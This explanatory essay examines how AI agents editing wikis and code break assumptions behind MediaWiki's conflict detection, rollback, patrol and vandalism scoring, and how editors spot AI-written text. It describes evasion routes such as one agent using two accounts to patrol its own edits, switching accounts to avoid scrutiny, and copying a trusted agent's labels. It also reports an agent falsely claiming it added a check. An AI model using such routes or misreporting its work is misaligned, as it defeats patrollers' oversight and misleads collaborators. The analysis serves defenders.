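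Letting agents message each other reduced textual clashes but made no significant difference to success. When an agent opened the conversation with a plan, the rate of textual clashes was 29.4%, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Agents were fairly good at agreeing who would edit which lines, but one pair that did so still failed because they had never discussed what values their code should use. In another case, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it was done. The other agent relied on this, but the check was missing from the merged code.

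Some of the failures must be ordinary bugs rather than clashes, though the single agent faced the same features and did much better. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better.

*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) tested up to five agents typing into the same file, using a method that prevents textual clashes by combining every keystroke in the same order on all copies. None of the 600 runs had a failed merge. But when Pugachev inspected 60 of them by hand, about 5–10% had semantic clashes, such as two declarations of the same thing. This estimate is weak because the paper also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which can't average out to 5–10%. Still, the study shows that removing textual clashes leaves semantic ones behind.

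Xia and colleagues found that the failure rate for combined AI changes varied greatly with the tasks. They first took 417 pairs of real pull requests to Django, a web framework, where both requests changed at least one file in common and the human solutions merged cleanly. Agents solved each task separately, and the researchers tested the solutions alone and then combined. In 834 runs, only one combination failed a test that both solutions had passed alone. The researchers then built tasks in which one change altered a function that the other agent had to use, for example by renaming it. Git merged these changes cleanly too, but 105 of 108 combinations (97%) failed.

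The 97% is weak evidence about ordinary work, because the researchers built those tasks to clash. The rate of one failure in 834 is probably too low, since developers and reviewers had already made the original requests compatible. An early version of the experiment had found far more clashes, but most were grading errors. The researchers had tested each solution only on its own task but tested the combination on both, so a solution that broke the other task by itself looked like a clash. It is still unknown how often semantic clashes occur in agents' unreviewed work.

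Conflicts between agents' edits still happen with recent models. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a project in which a main agent using GPT-6.1 Sol handed parts of the work to other agents. One of these agents called another's module with an argument the module didn't accept. This made 34 tests fail, and a third agent took 80 minutes to fix the module.

### Claiming a file before changing it

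One way to avoid edit conflicts is to keep agents from working on the same thing at the same time. On Wikipedia, an editor planning a long editing session can put an "in use" notice on the page, asking others to wait, and remove it afterwards. MediaWiki doesn't enforce the notice.

*AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) gave agents a tool for claiming files. If another agent already holds a file, the tool rejects the claim, and the agent that made it should pick a different file. Two agents used the tool to build a financial ledger of at least 15 files, and a language model scored the results from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.669 with claims, 0.544 for a single agent, and 0.456 when two agents worked separately and the researchers combined their files afterwards.

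In the experiment behind the last figure, when both agents had written the same file, the researchers kept the later version and discarded the other without running diff3. The result shows that claims worked better than overwriting, but leaves open whether they work better than a three-way merge. A closer comparison is with agents that shared a workspace and had instructions to cooperate, but no claiming tool. They scored 0.588, and with only seven runs the difference could be chance. The claims also weren't binding, and agents sometimes edited another agent's file when that agent got stuck.

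Claims also slow work down. Subramanian and colleagues simulated 97 repositories using the recorded timing of agents' pull requests. Handling the requests one at a time removed all overlaps between files, but the queue took 167% longer in the median repository. A program that delayed only the requests it predicted would overlap avoided a median of 91.7% of the overlaps, but increased the time by 65%. The simulation assumed that the agents would not have reacted to the delays.

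In the grant example, a claim on the plan would make the second agent wait until the first had changed the deadline. This prevents the mistake only if the second agent then rereads the plan. If the draft date belongs in a separate calendar, the agents can each claim their own page and still contradict each other.

### Testing after each merge

Each agent in a semantic clash may have tested its own work and found nothing wrong. Somebody therefore has to rerun the tests on the merged code, ideally after every merge, so that a failure can be traced to the change that caused it.

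Subramanian and colleagues propose checking, in a fixed order, whether the texts merge, whether the program builds, whether it passes its tests, and whether it meets a formal specification if there is one. The checks that take the least work come first, and they never treat passing one as evidence about the next. They tried out only the first check. In the example of the renamed function, the texts would merge, but the build would fail in a language with a compiler. In Python, the mistake would reach the tests.

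Tests catch only the problems someone thought to test for. To catch the outdated price, a test has to look up a price, change it with the new bulk function and look it up again. The agents that wrote the cache and the bulk function didn't know about each other's work, so neither had a reason to write that test. More checking by the agents may not be enough. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, most losses of working tests came after the main agent had re-checked the code.

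Documents rarely have tests. For some facts, editors can avoid the problem by storing them once. If the plan and the calendar both take the deadline from the same data field and calculate the draft date from it, moving the deadline moves both dates. Wikidata does this for Wikipedia's language links. But many parts of a plan depend on other parts in ways that are hard to turn into a formula.

### Declaring what an agent read and assumed

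The second agent went wrong because it relied on a deadline that had changed since it read the plan. If the software has a record of what each agent has read, it can check for such changes before saving the agent's work.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, built STORM, a system that does this for files. It records the version of every file an agent opens. If any of those files has a newer version when the agent tries to save a change, STORM rejects the change and sends the agent the current text with a list of what else has changed. In the grant example, the second agent's save would fail, and the agent could then read the new deadline and write 24 April. This would also work if the draft date were in a separate calendar, as long as the agent had opened the plan through STORM.

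The researchers tested STORM on 16 Python projects in which agents had to fill in the functions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, STORM passed an average of 82.5% of each project's tests, compared with 63.8% when agents worked on separate copies and merged them at the end, and 66.4% for a single agent. With two other models, STORM again did better than separate copies but averaged slightly below a single agent. STORM's agents also left comments in the code explaining what each part was for, so the version check may not account for the whole improvement.

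A check like this blocks many harmless changes. Even if someone had only corrected a spelling mistake in the plan, STORM would have rejected the draft date. Zheng and colleagues measured this problem with 16 kinds of database operation, such as approving a stored copy of some data for use. An auditor's note changes the record's version but, unlike a failed validation, doesn't affect whether the copy is fit to use. A check on the version blocked 80% of the harmless cases, though this percentage depends on the mix of cases the researchers chose. A check on the declared conditions, such as "validation has passed", blocked none of them.

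But the condition check can catch only problems that somebody has thought to declare. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the conditions didn't cover, and the check missed all five. Conditions are also easier to check in a database than in a document. A program can look up whether a field is set to "passed", but a person or another language model has to judge whether a rewritten paragraph still implies a deadline of 1 May, and either can get it wrong.

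Agents may also fail to declare something they read. *S-Bus* (2026) instead reconstructs what each agent has read from its network traffic, though it can't record anything that reaches an agent by another route. A system that checks only when an agent saves something can also miss outdated information. In an experiment in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), one agent wrote a ticket and then revised it. A second agent had read the first version and passed its decision on to others. The second agent never saved anything, so the system never checked whether its information was out of date. This happened in 3% of the sessions.

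Agents could instead tell each other what they are changing. Xia and colleagues gave the second agent a short message describing the first agent's finished change, which prevented the failure in 82% of runs on their constructed tasks. Messages helped much less in CooperBench, where the agents wrote their own while working, and these were often vague, late or wrong. Xia and colleagues generated theirs from a template, so they were always complete and correct. Nobody has yet shown that agents can reliably write messages as good as the template's.

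Once an agent learns that something it relied on has changed, it has to redo some of its work. For an agent that has been running for hours, starting over can mean repeating hours of work. *CoAgent* (2026) has the agent search the record of what it read and wrote for steps that depended on the outdated information, and repeat only those. In the grant example, the agent would recalculate the draft date and leave its other changes as they were.

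## One account, one author

The third premise is that an account identifies one author, so patrollers can infer something about an account's other edits from one bad edit. MediaWiki's programmers relied on the same idea in several places. It works well for people who write their own edits, because they edit one page at a time and their knowledge and habits change little from week to week. But an operator can run twenty agents under one account, or one agent under twenty accounts, and a person can let an assistant write under their login.

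### Where MediaWiki relies on the account name

Suppose an operator runs two agents under the account BridgeHelper, and both fetch the article about the bridge at noon. The first corrects the opening year and saves at 12:05. The second repairs a dead link near the bottom of the page. At 12:10 it saves its copy of the whole text, which still has the wrong year.

Wikimedia's *Code Coverage*, which prints MediaWiki's source code next to a record of which lines its tests run, shows what happens next. The software finds a revision newer than noon and registers an edit conflict. It then checks whether any other account has edited the page since noon. None has, so it drops the conflict, skips the merge and saves the second agent's text unchanged. This restores the wrong year, and neither agent gets an error message.

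If the second agent had used a different account, diff3 would have combined the two changes, because they are on different lines. The page history also makes the loss look deliberate. It shows BridgeHelper changing the year and changing it back five minutes later, as people do when they notice their own mistake.

The rule is at least as old as 2003. At the time, people often saved a page, noticed a typo, went back in the browser and saved again from the old edit form, which conflicted with their first save. A developer explains in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Do not suppress conflicts for same user edits* that ignoring the conflict was reasonable because the old form still contained the person's first changes, so they had in effect already merged the two versions. This isn't true of two agents, because the second has never seen what the first wrote.

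The original rule was broader and could destroy other people's work too. It applied whenever the latest revision came from the same account, even if somebody else had edited in between. *Edit conflict resolution fails when one user edits multiple times*, a bug report by andreengels, describes this happening with a bot that someone ran twice at once. Both runs read a page, and then a person edited it. The first run saved, and MediaWiki merged its change with the person's. When the second run saved, the latest revision belonged to its own account, so its text replaced the whole page and the person's edit disappeared.

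In 2008 a developer narrowed the rule to cases where nobody else has edited since the starting revision. In *userWasLastToEdit function's revisions limit shouldn't be hard-coded*, nsk reported that the new check read only the first 20 revisions after that point. nsk asked for an adjustable limit but didn't get one. People rarely save a page 20 times while someone else has it open, but a group of agents might. If agents sharing one account made 20 edits and a person then made the 21st, the check would have missed the person's edit.

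A person and a tool can overwrite each other in the same way. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Do not suppress edit conflicts for same user via different tools* describes a tool that fetches pages in batches and saves them later under its user's login. If the user edits one of those pages by hand in the meantime, the tool's save discards the manual edit. The ticket proposes reporting a conflict in this case. Warning a user who is about to save over the tool's edit would be harder, because MediaWiki may not be able to detect that a tool made that edit.

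An agent that switches between accounts avoids the problem, since MediaWiki treats its earlier edits as a stranger's and tries to merge them.

Developers have disagreed for years about dropping the rule. One person asked for its removal, arguing that a false alarm does much less harm than a lost change that nobody notices. An opponent replied that someone who adds a short answer to a busy discussion page shouldn't have to face a diff of the entire page, and the developers declined the request. In a later ticket, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Do not overwrite edits when conflicting with self*, a developer tested two browsers and found that the back button now loads the current text. The developer concluded that the rule no longer helps anyone and causes people who edit in several tabs to lose work. The ticket was still open in March 2026, and in October 2026 the API's source code, as shown in Wikimedia's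 *Code Coverage*, still had a comment alerting programmers to the check.

Operators can keep agents that share an account from overwriting each other's edits by having each agent identify the version it started from by revision number alone. A save then fails if it clashes with the account's own earlier edit, according to MediaWiki's *Apihelp-edit-param-baserevid*. If the agent sends the version's time, even if it also sends the number, "Self-conflicts are ignored", according to MediaWiki's *Apihelp-edit-param-basetimestamp*, and the new save overwrites the earlier edit. MediaWiki also keeps conflict detection on for agents that save one section of a page at a time.

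Rollback goes by the account name too, since it removes the latest unbroken run of edits by one account. An older part of MediaWiki's code, *ApiQueryRevisions.php*, even builds the token that authorises a rollback from the page title and the account name. If three agents share an account and one of them damages a page that the other two have just improved, a single click removes the work of all three. Rolling back an assistant's mistake can also remove an hour of research by the person whose login it shares. When an agent uses several accounts, rollback can remove too little. If the agent makes a bad edit as User A and then another as User B, rolling back B's edit restores A's bad version.

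MediaWiki also stops an account from marking its own edits as patrolled unless it has the autopatrol right, according to MediaWiki's API documentation. The rule is meant to get a second person to look, but the software can only compare account names. An agent with two accounts can use one to approve the other's edits, provided the approving account has permission to patrol. Two agents that share an account can't approve each other's edits, even if they run different models and one might well catch the other's mistakes. Someone who has carefully read an edit that an assistant saved under their login can't mark it as patrolled either. On most Wikimedia sites this matters only for new pages. Notes from March 2017 on Wikimedia Phabricator list 94 wikis with patrol marks for all edits, while nearly every wiki had them for new pages.

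The autopatrol right exempts an account from patrol. Only administrators have it by default, according to MediaWiki's help page on patrolled edits, but a wiki can give it to others. When someone saves a page, MediaWiki checks whether the account has the right and, if so, marks the edit as autopatrolled, whatever the edit contains. Laxström's logging code in *PatrolLog.php* skips these automatic marks, so they don't appear in the patrol log.

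An administrator who connects an assistant to their own login gives it an exemption from patrolling that colleagues meant for a person. If ten agents share an exempt account, the exemption covers even the worst of them. An agent that keeps switching to new accounts doesn't get the exemption, because each new account starts without it.

### What patrollers gain from account names

Patrollers depend on account names because one find can lead to many others. Suppose they check 2% of all edits, chosen at random, and recognise every bad edit they open. An account makes 40 bad edits. Each has a 0.98 chance of escaping, so all 40 escape with a probability of 0.98^40, or about 0.446. The chance that patrollers see at least one is

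1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 0.554,

or about 55%. Whoever finds it opens the account's list of contributions and reverts the other 39.

If the 40 bad edits come from 40 different accounts, the chance of finding at least one is the same, because edits are checked at random regardless of account. But finding one no longer leads to the others, so the ones that weren't checked stay. The table shows how quickly the benefit shrinks as the same 40 edits are spread over more accounts.

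| Accounts used | Bad edits per account | Chance of at least one find | Bad edits removed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55% | 22.2 |
| 4 | 10 | 55% | 7.3 |
| 10 | 4 | 55% | 3.1 |
| 40 | 1 | 55% | 0.8 |

Patrollers would have to check 55% of everything on the wiki, instead of 2%, to remove 22 of the 40 edits in the bottom row. Agents can also get new names easily. The agents that posted on the German site DSEwiki in 2026 gave themselves 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

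When many agents share one account, a patroller who finds a bad edit has too many others to check. Suppose ten agents have each made 100 edits under the same name, and one of them made all 40 bad ones. After finding one bad edit, the patroller has 999 others to check, 39 of them bad. At a minute per diff, that takes almost 17 hours. Reverting all the edits would be much faster but would remove 960 good ones.

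A shared account can also make the find nearly worthless as evidence. Imagine a wiki where 5% of accounts belong to vandals, half of whose edits are bad, and 95% belong to ordinary editors, who get 1% of their edits wrong. If all accounts are equally active, the chance that a random edit is bad is

0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0345,

or about 3.5%. Vandals make 0.025 of that 0.0345, so after one bad edit there is a 72% chance that the account is a vandal's. The chance that its next edit is bad rises to about 37%, more than ten times the starting figure, and the patroller has good reason to keep reading.

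Now suppose a thousand agents, with the same mix of bad and ordinary, share one account, and each edit comes from an agent picked at random. A bad edit still suggests that the agent that made it is bad. But the next edit almost certainly comes from a different agent, so its chance of being bad is still about 3.5%. The patroller has learned something about one agent but can't tell which other edits it made.

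### Rules about shared and multiple accounts

People shared accounts and used several at once long before AI agents existed, and wikis have rules about both. Wikipedia's username policy requires a name to represent an individual and bans names that suggest a shared account. Under its policy on sockpuppetry, the deceptive use of several accounts by one person, Wikipedia generally forbids and blocks shared accounts because an account "represents your edits as an individual". It also prohibits switching accounts to avoid scrutiny.

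Administrators have enforced this rule against respectable institutions. In Wikipedia's *Username policy/Archive 22* (2015), an administrator recalls blocking the account of the Swiss National Library, whose staff had said openly that several people used it and always would. Other administrators upheld the block. The German Wikipedia and Wikimedia Commons allow such accounts, so patrollers there already have to treat some usernames as belonging to an institution whose staff changes.

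When operators cooperate, rules like these could solve much of the problem. Giving each agent its own account would restore normal conflict detection between agents, keep a rollback of one agent's edits from removing another's, and separate a person's edits from their assistant's. Wikipedia's bots already have their own accounts.

Wikis depend on investigation to catch operators who hide what they are doing. Volunteers compare which pages the suspected accounts edit, when they are active and how they write, and a small group of trusted users can look up their network addresses. Agents weaken each of these clues. Two accounts may write alike because unrelated operators use the same model, while one operator can tell each of twenty agents to write in a different style and work at different hours. Many agents run on rented servers, so a shared network address may show only that two operators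 use the same hosting company. Investigating an account also takes people far longer than the few seconds needed to create one.

The rules also define an author as a person, so an operator can follow them and still mislead patrollers. An account meets the single-individual requirement if one person controls it and nobody else has the password, even if that person is running fifty sessions under it at once with three different models.

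### When the author changes but the name does not

An account has made 1,000 edits without an error, and the wiki has exempted it from patrol. The operator then replaces its model with a cheaper one. The account keeps its name, password and autopatrol right, so the new model's edits appear in the feed as the work of a trusted editor.

Some of the old record still applies after the model changes. If the operator keeps the same instructions, sources and tests, the errors that these prevented should remain rare. But the record contains no evidence about how well the new model reads a table or handles conflicting sources. Patrollers would do best to treat the first few dozen edits after the change as a newcomer's, but they may not know about the change because MediaWiki doesn't record which model an agent runs. Even the operator may not notice if the supplier updates the model without changing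 its name.

Two accounts can also have different owners but much the same author. For example, two companies might run agents on the same model, which tends to read 03/04/1932 as 4 March when the source means 3 April. A patroller who finds this mistake in one account's edits has good reason to look for it in the other's. The companies may never have heard of each other, so a sockpuppet investigation would be the wrong response, and one limited to ownership would correctly find no connection.

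The same resemblance makes agents poor checks on each other. MediaWiki would let the second company's agent patrol the first company's edits, because the account names differ. If that agent misreads the date in the same way, it will find that the edit matches the source and approve it. Two accounts that support the same reading on a discussion page look like two opinions, although the second adds little to the first.

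The hardest case is a paragraph that an agent drafts and a person saves without reading. The page history shows the person's name. If she has edited carefully for ten years, patrollers will probably skip the edit, but she earned that record by checking her sources, and she hasn't checked these. It makes sense to treat the agent as the author when judging what else may be wrong, but the person who saved the edit is the one to ask for an explanation or a correction.

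If she had read the draft closely, her record would count again, but for less than if she had written it herself, because people can miss errors in fluent text that they would never have made themselves. A patroller can't tell from the diff how closely she read the draft. If she sometimes writes her own edits and sometimes saves drafts unread, the patroller also can't tell from one bad edit which of her other edits to worry about.

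### Choosing a better unit of trust

Reviewers could judge agents' edits by something other than the account, and the best choice depends on what caused the mistake. Suppose an operator has several agents use a county register to add opening years to 200 articles about bridges, and a patroller finds a wrong year in one article. Each row of the table gives a possible cause and the edits it makes suspect.

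| Unit | A mistake it would explain | Other edits to check |
|---|---|---|
| Session | The agent misread a column heading when it opened the register | The rest of that session |
| Task | The register gives the year that work began, not the year of opening | All 200 articles, whichever agents edited them |
| Model version | The model often misreads dates in this format | Edits with such dates by any agent that runs the model |
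| Operator | Standing instructions tell agents never to leave a field blank, so they guess | All work by the operator's agents, on this task and others |
| Account | Someone has stolen the password | Everything saved under the name since the theft |

The patroller can narrow down the explanation with a few more checks. She can open another edit from the same session, then one from a different session on the same task. If the first is wrong and the second is right, the problem is probably confined to that session. If both are wrong in the same way, she should suspect the register or the instructions and look at the whole task. If the operator's agents also get years wrong in unrelated tasks, the cause is more likely the model or the standing instructions, and checking another operator's agents on the same model can help her decide between them. She can't make any of these comparisons if the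 history shows only account names.

Small units help trace mistakes but contain too few edits to establish trust. An agent might make 20 edits in a session, all correct. An agent that gets 14% of its edits wrong would still produce such a run about one time in twenty, so the run doesn't rule out a high error rate. With 1,000 correct edits, the same reasoning rules out error rates much above 0.3%. This holds only if the edits came from the same source and were about equally difficult, which an account name can't guarantee when agents are involved.

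The model version offers the most evidence, since thousands of operators may use the same one. But it is also the least precise guide to a particular edit, because a model that corrects spelling reliably may do badly when its operator gives it vague instructions and an outdated source. Trust in an operator carries over when the model changes, and the operator is someone who can answer questions. That trust is less useful when the operator is a large company with hundreds of unrelated projects.

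Reviewers can also combine units. Pywikibot's *scripts/patrol.py*, which marks edits as patrolled automatically, uses a list that pairs each trusted account with particular pages or with all pages whose titles start with a given prefix. It marks the account's edits to those pages and leaves its other edits for a person to review. For agents, a wiki could narrow the exemption further. For example, it could exempt one operator's agents only when they repair links with a named model, and end the exemption if the operator changes the model or gives them a different task.

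MediaWiki can already record some of the necessary information. A program can attach tags to an edit when it saves through the API, and patrollers can filter the feed by tag. According to MediaWiki's 2016 API documentation, someone has to define each tag by hand before it can be used, but by default any registered user can then apply it. Tags would work for model versions and large tasks, which are few and last for weeks, but defining one for each session would be impractical because there may be hundreds a day. An agent would have to put the session number in the edit summary instead.

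The operator would supply all of these labels. MediaWiki can confirm that a program has logged in to an account, but not which model wrote the text, whether two edits came from the same session, or whether a person read the draft. An operator who wants to avoid attention can leave the labels out or copy those of a trusted agent. A wiki could send every unlabelled edit from an agent's account to a patroller, which would give honest operators a reason to use the labels. This wouldn't catch false labels, or agents working under accounts that appear to belong to people.

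## How patrollers notice a bad edit

The fourth premise is that patrollers can recognize a bad edit when they look at it. They usually can when the fault is visible in the diff, as with an obscenity or a half-deleted page, and Wikipedia's programmers have spent years building tools to find such edits. AI agents are less likely to make such mistakes. Their errors are more often in well-written sentences with real references, and a patroller can find them only by opening the source or reading the rest of the document.

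### Patrol marks, filters and scores

A patrol mark shows that someone has checked an edit, but not how. A patroller who glanced at the diff leaves the same mark as one who read the cited book, and other patrollers skip the edit in both cases.

Feed filters narrow the recent-changes feed, for example to edits by new accounts. Edit filters act earlier, when someone tries to save a page. Trusted volunteers write them as rules, such as one that detects new accounts removing most of an article. According to *Wichtige Fragen*, a set of research notes on edit filters, these filters can warn the editor or refuse the edit, and the editor can then report a false alarm. A rule catches only what somebody has described in advance, so it works well against a vandal who keeps posting the same insult.

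Machine scores can cover edits that don't fit a simple rule. A program trained on past edits scores each new edit from 0 to 1, with higher scores for edits that look more like vandalism. Patrollers can check the highest-scoring edits first, or a bot can revert them automatically.

### ClueBot NG and ORES

Early anti-vandalism bots on Wikipedia used lists of forbidden words and other handwritten rules. They caught only about 5–10% of vandalism, according to *User:ClueBot NG*, the page of the bot that replaced them on the English Wikipedia. ClueBot NG learns from edits that volunteers have sorted into vandalism and constructive work. It counts how often each word and pair of words appears in each group. A neural network combines these counts with other statistics about an edit to score how likely the edit is to be vandalism.

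The people who run ClueBot NG limit the share of good edits it may revert by mistake, and the software finds the cut-off score that catches the most vandalism within that limit. At a limit of 0.25%, the bot caught about 55% of vandalism. They later lowered the limit to 0.1%, and it caught about 40%. On a wiki with 95,000 good edits and 5,000 bad ones, the looser setting would revert 2,750 bad edits and about 238 good ones. The stricter setting would revert 2,000 bad edits and 95 good ones, leaving 3,000 bad edits for people to find.

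ClueBot NG also leaves some high-scoring edits in place. It doesn't revert edits by accounts on its trusted list, or by accounts with many edits and few warnings.

In the first half of 2011, ClueBot NG broke down four times, for days or weeks at a stretch. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used these breakdowns to measure the bot's effect. Without it, reverts took almost twice as long. *Recent research* (2013), in Wikipedia's community newspaper The Signpost, explains that bots make most of their reverts within a minute, and no other tool was doing this early work. A smaller share of edits was reverted at first, but people and other tools eventually found the bad ones.

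The bot made patrol faster, but mostly by catching bad edits that people could also recognise. If an agent's error looks like a good edit, more time with the diff won't help patrollers in the same way.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia's servers, later built a scoring service called ORES for many languages and let anyone use its scores in their own tools. In tests reported in *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019), the English model flagged 412 of the 743 damaging edits in a set of 19,445, and wrongly flagged 713 good edits. With a lower cut-off, such a model can take 90% of edits off the patrollers' list and still leave almost all of the most blatant vandalism on it. Halfaker and Geiger estimate that this would reduce the daily reading for all Wikipedias from 483 hours to about 48, at ten edits a minute. Six seconds per edit is too short to open a cited source, so the estimate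 applies only to faults that are obvious in the diff.

### How much a coloured dot changes

TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, measured whether patrollers on 23 language editions of Wikipedia act on ORES scores. In the feed, patrollers could see a coloured dot next to any edit whose score passed a set limit. Edits just above the limit should be about as good as edits just below it, so if patrollers revert the ones just above it much more often, the dot is probably the reason.

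The table gives the study's estimates for the English Wikipedia. It counts reverts within 48 hours.

| Meaning of the dot | Reverted just below the limit (no dot) | Reverted just above it (dot) |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | About 6% | About 17% |
| Likely damaging | About 25% | About 47% |
| Very likely damaging | About 73% | About 80% |

At the lowest limit, the dot tripled the chance of a revert. It seems more likely that patrollers had missed many bad edits without a dot than that they trusted the dot and reverted good edits. If they had reverted good edits, other editors should have restored more of the reverted edits. TeBlunthuis and colleagues checked this for edits by people without an account. At the "likely damaging" limit, other editors undid about 3.1% of reverts of edits without a dot and 2.8% of reverts of edits with one, and there was no clear change at the lowest limit.

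The dots also made patrollers rely less on who had made an edit. When an edit scored just below the lowest limit for a dot, patrollers reverted 13.5% of those by people without an account but only 4.6% of those by registered editors. When an edit had a dot, they reverted 19.2% and 14.3%. The dots had drawn attention to bad edits by registered editors, whom patrollers tended to trust.

Among registered editors, the dot raised the revert rate from 5.6% to 18.1% for those without a profile page, but only from 4% to 7.4% for those with one. Patrollers may therefore be less likely to revert an agent's dotted edit if the agent works under an established account. The study can't show how patrollers treat edits far from the limits, and its result for the highest limit is the least reliable because bots on some wikis automatically revert edits at that level.

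### The tools in use now

Newer models estimate how likely someone is to revert an edit. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023) describes one in which a language model first processes the changes to the text. A second program then combines the result with the size of the change, the language of the page and information about the editor.

Automoderator, a Wikimedia Foundation tool, reverts edits that score above a cut-off that each wiki chooses. One of the two models it can use supports 47 languages, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. Albon, who worked on the tool at the Foundation, says the Turkish Wikipedia has set its cut-off at about 0.985, and that the aim is to spare volunteers from dealing with things like swear words in articles.

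A cut-off that suits one wiki can be wrong for another. The Foundation's developers had estimated from the Indonesian Wikipedia that about 1% of Automoderator's reverts would be wrong at a cut-off of 0.87. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator*, they tested that cut-off on 4,508 edits people made to the Simple English Wikipedia in the last week of January 2026. Automoderator would have reverted about 580 of them, while everyone on the wiki together made 509 reverts that week. One of the developers concluded that the cut-off was probably wrong for this wiki, since Automoderator shouldn't be able to find every bad edit and the wiki's editors were unlikely to be missing many.

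That comparison uses existing reverts as a rough guide to how many bad edits there were. Revert-risk models also learn from reverts, so if nobody notices the wrong opening year in the bridge article, that edit enters the training data as an example of a good one. A model can learn to find bad edits faster than patrollers do, but it learns little from this data about the kinds of error that patrollers regularly miss.

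The newest of these models is for Wikidata, the database that supplies many of Wikipedia's facts. Its entries consist mostly of short statements, such as one naming Bulgaria's national anthem. In 2017 a vandal changed the anthem to the pop hit "Despacito", and iPhones began giving that answer to people who asked. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) presents the model, which converts each changed statement into a line of text, scores it with a language model, and combines that score with information about the account and the edit.

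With this system, patrollers would have to check 29% of edits to find 99% of the vandalism, compared with 55% under ORES. A version that used only the content of each edit did about as well as one that used only facts about the editor and the edit, such as the age of the account. Earlier models couldn't do this, and it is useful when patrollers can't tell much from an account name about who wrote an edit. A language model can identify a pop song as an unlikely national anthem, but it has no similar basis for judging whether a bridge opened in 1932 or 1923.

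In 2025 the system still needed testing with editors before Wikidata could adopt it. Trokhymovych and colleagues had also asked an experienced editor to label 1,000 edits as "keep" or "revert". They chose edits from across the full range of scores, so the sample isn't typical of Wikidata. The editor was unsure about 245 of them. The researchers left those out when they measured accuracy, so the result covers only the edits the editor could judge.

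### Signals that a fluent edit lacks

Suppose an agent adds this sentence to the article about the bridge: "It carried 4,000 vehicles a day in its first year." The agent cites a county report and writes the edit summary "added traffic figures with source". But the report gives 4,000 vehicles a week.

The usual tools have little evidence that the edit is bad. All the words are common in good edits, so ClueBot NG's word counts lower the edit's vandalism score. The agent hasn't deleted anything, so the filters for blanking don't trigger. The formatting is correct and there is a reference. If the agent is using an established account, the information about the editor lowers the score further, and ClueBot NG wouldn't revert the edit even if the score were high.

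Some warning signs could remain, such as a new account or one that has edited thirty articles in ten minutes. But these signs apply equally to the agent's correct edits, so patrollers can use them to decide which account to check, but not to find which of its thirty edits contains the wrong figure.

AI text also removes a clue that human readers relied on. Sage Ross, a longtime Wikipedia editor, told a panel in September 2026 that editors used to judge how far to trust a newcomer partly by whether the writing was coherent and showed familiarity with the subject. According to Wiki Education's report on the panel, *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), Ross said that AI's plausible text "really breaks down those signals". Writing neutral, encyclopedic prose also used to take some effort for anyone trying to promote a product, and now it takes almost none.

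The published accuracy figures are weak evidence about AI agents because the Wikidata researchers trained and tested their system only on edits that people made through the website, and TeBlunthuis and colleagues excluded bot edits.

### How editors recognise AI text

In 2023 a few Wikipedia editors noticed unnatural prose in some articles and found they could produce much the same style with ChatGPT. They founded WikiProject AI Cleanup to collect what they had learned, according to 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*. The easiest articles to spot contained remarks the chatbot had addressed to its user. CAMD's *Wikipedia WikiProject AI Cleanup* gives the example "as of my last knowledge update".

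Other early signs were stock phrases such as "stands as a testament" and concluding sections that an encyclopedia article doesn't need. By 2025 the editors were looking more at how sentences were built. For example, AI text tended to overuse groups of three and to deny one thing before asserting another. Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), a machine-written summary of an interview with co-founder Ellia Lebleu, adds that such habits become significant only when they accumulate. The volunteers also consider an editor's speed, and would be suspicious of five articles of several thousand words in five minutes.

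*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) gave the first systematic estimates of how much AI text Wikipedia was receiving. The researchers ran two detectors on new articles, each set to flag only 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. At that setting, the detectors flagged more than 5% of new articles in English. False alarms could explain only about a fifth of that. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff treat the figure, now two years old, as a lower bound.

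To deal with the worst cases, English Wikipedia's editors adopted a rule, G15, that lets administrators delete some AI-written pages without the usual discussion. Under the main wording, reproduced in Bjork-James (2026), *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, a page qualifies if it contains text meant for the chatbot's user, implausible references to works that don't exist, or nonsensical citations. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* argued that the ability to produce bogus content quickly is a problem if others can't delete it just as quickly.

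"Any reasonable human review" would have removed all three. The rule therefore identifies pages that nobody read before posting, which is a sensible test for deletion without discussion. It doesn't cover a new paragraph in an old article, and it misses a page whose author deleted the chatbot's closing remark but left the false claims. A March 2026 guideline restricts AI-written text more broadly, but patrollers still have to recognise such text.

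Real references can be just as misleading as invented ones. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives an example from the article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. An AI-written passage there cited real German and French works that were off topic. The French one was about a different species. The passage would have seemed well sourced to a patroller who only checked for a reference.

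### What happened when people checked the citations

Wiki Education, a non-profit that helps students and other newcomers write for Wikipedia, has checked citations on a larger scale. It brings in about 19% of the English Wikipedia's new active editors. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how Wiki Education ran all 3,078 articles that its participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram flagged 178, none from before the release of ChatGPT. About half of Wiki Education's staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 reviewing the flagged articles.

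Only 7% of the flagged articles cited invented sources, fewer than expected. In more than two-thirds, a cited source was real and seemed relevant but didn't contain the information in the sentence citing it. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every sentence with a citation had this problem.

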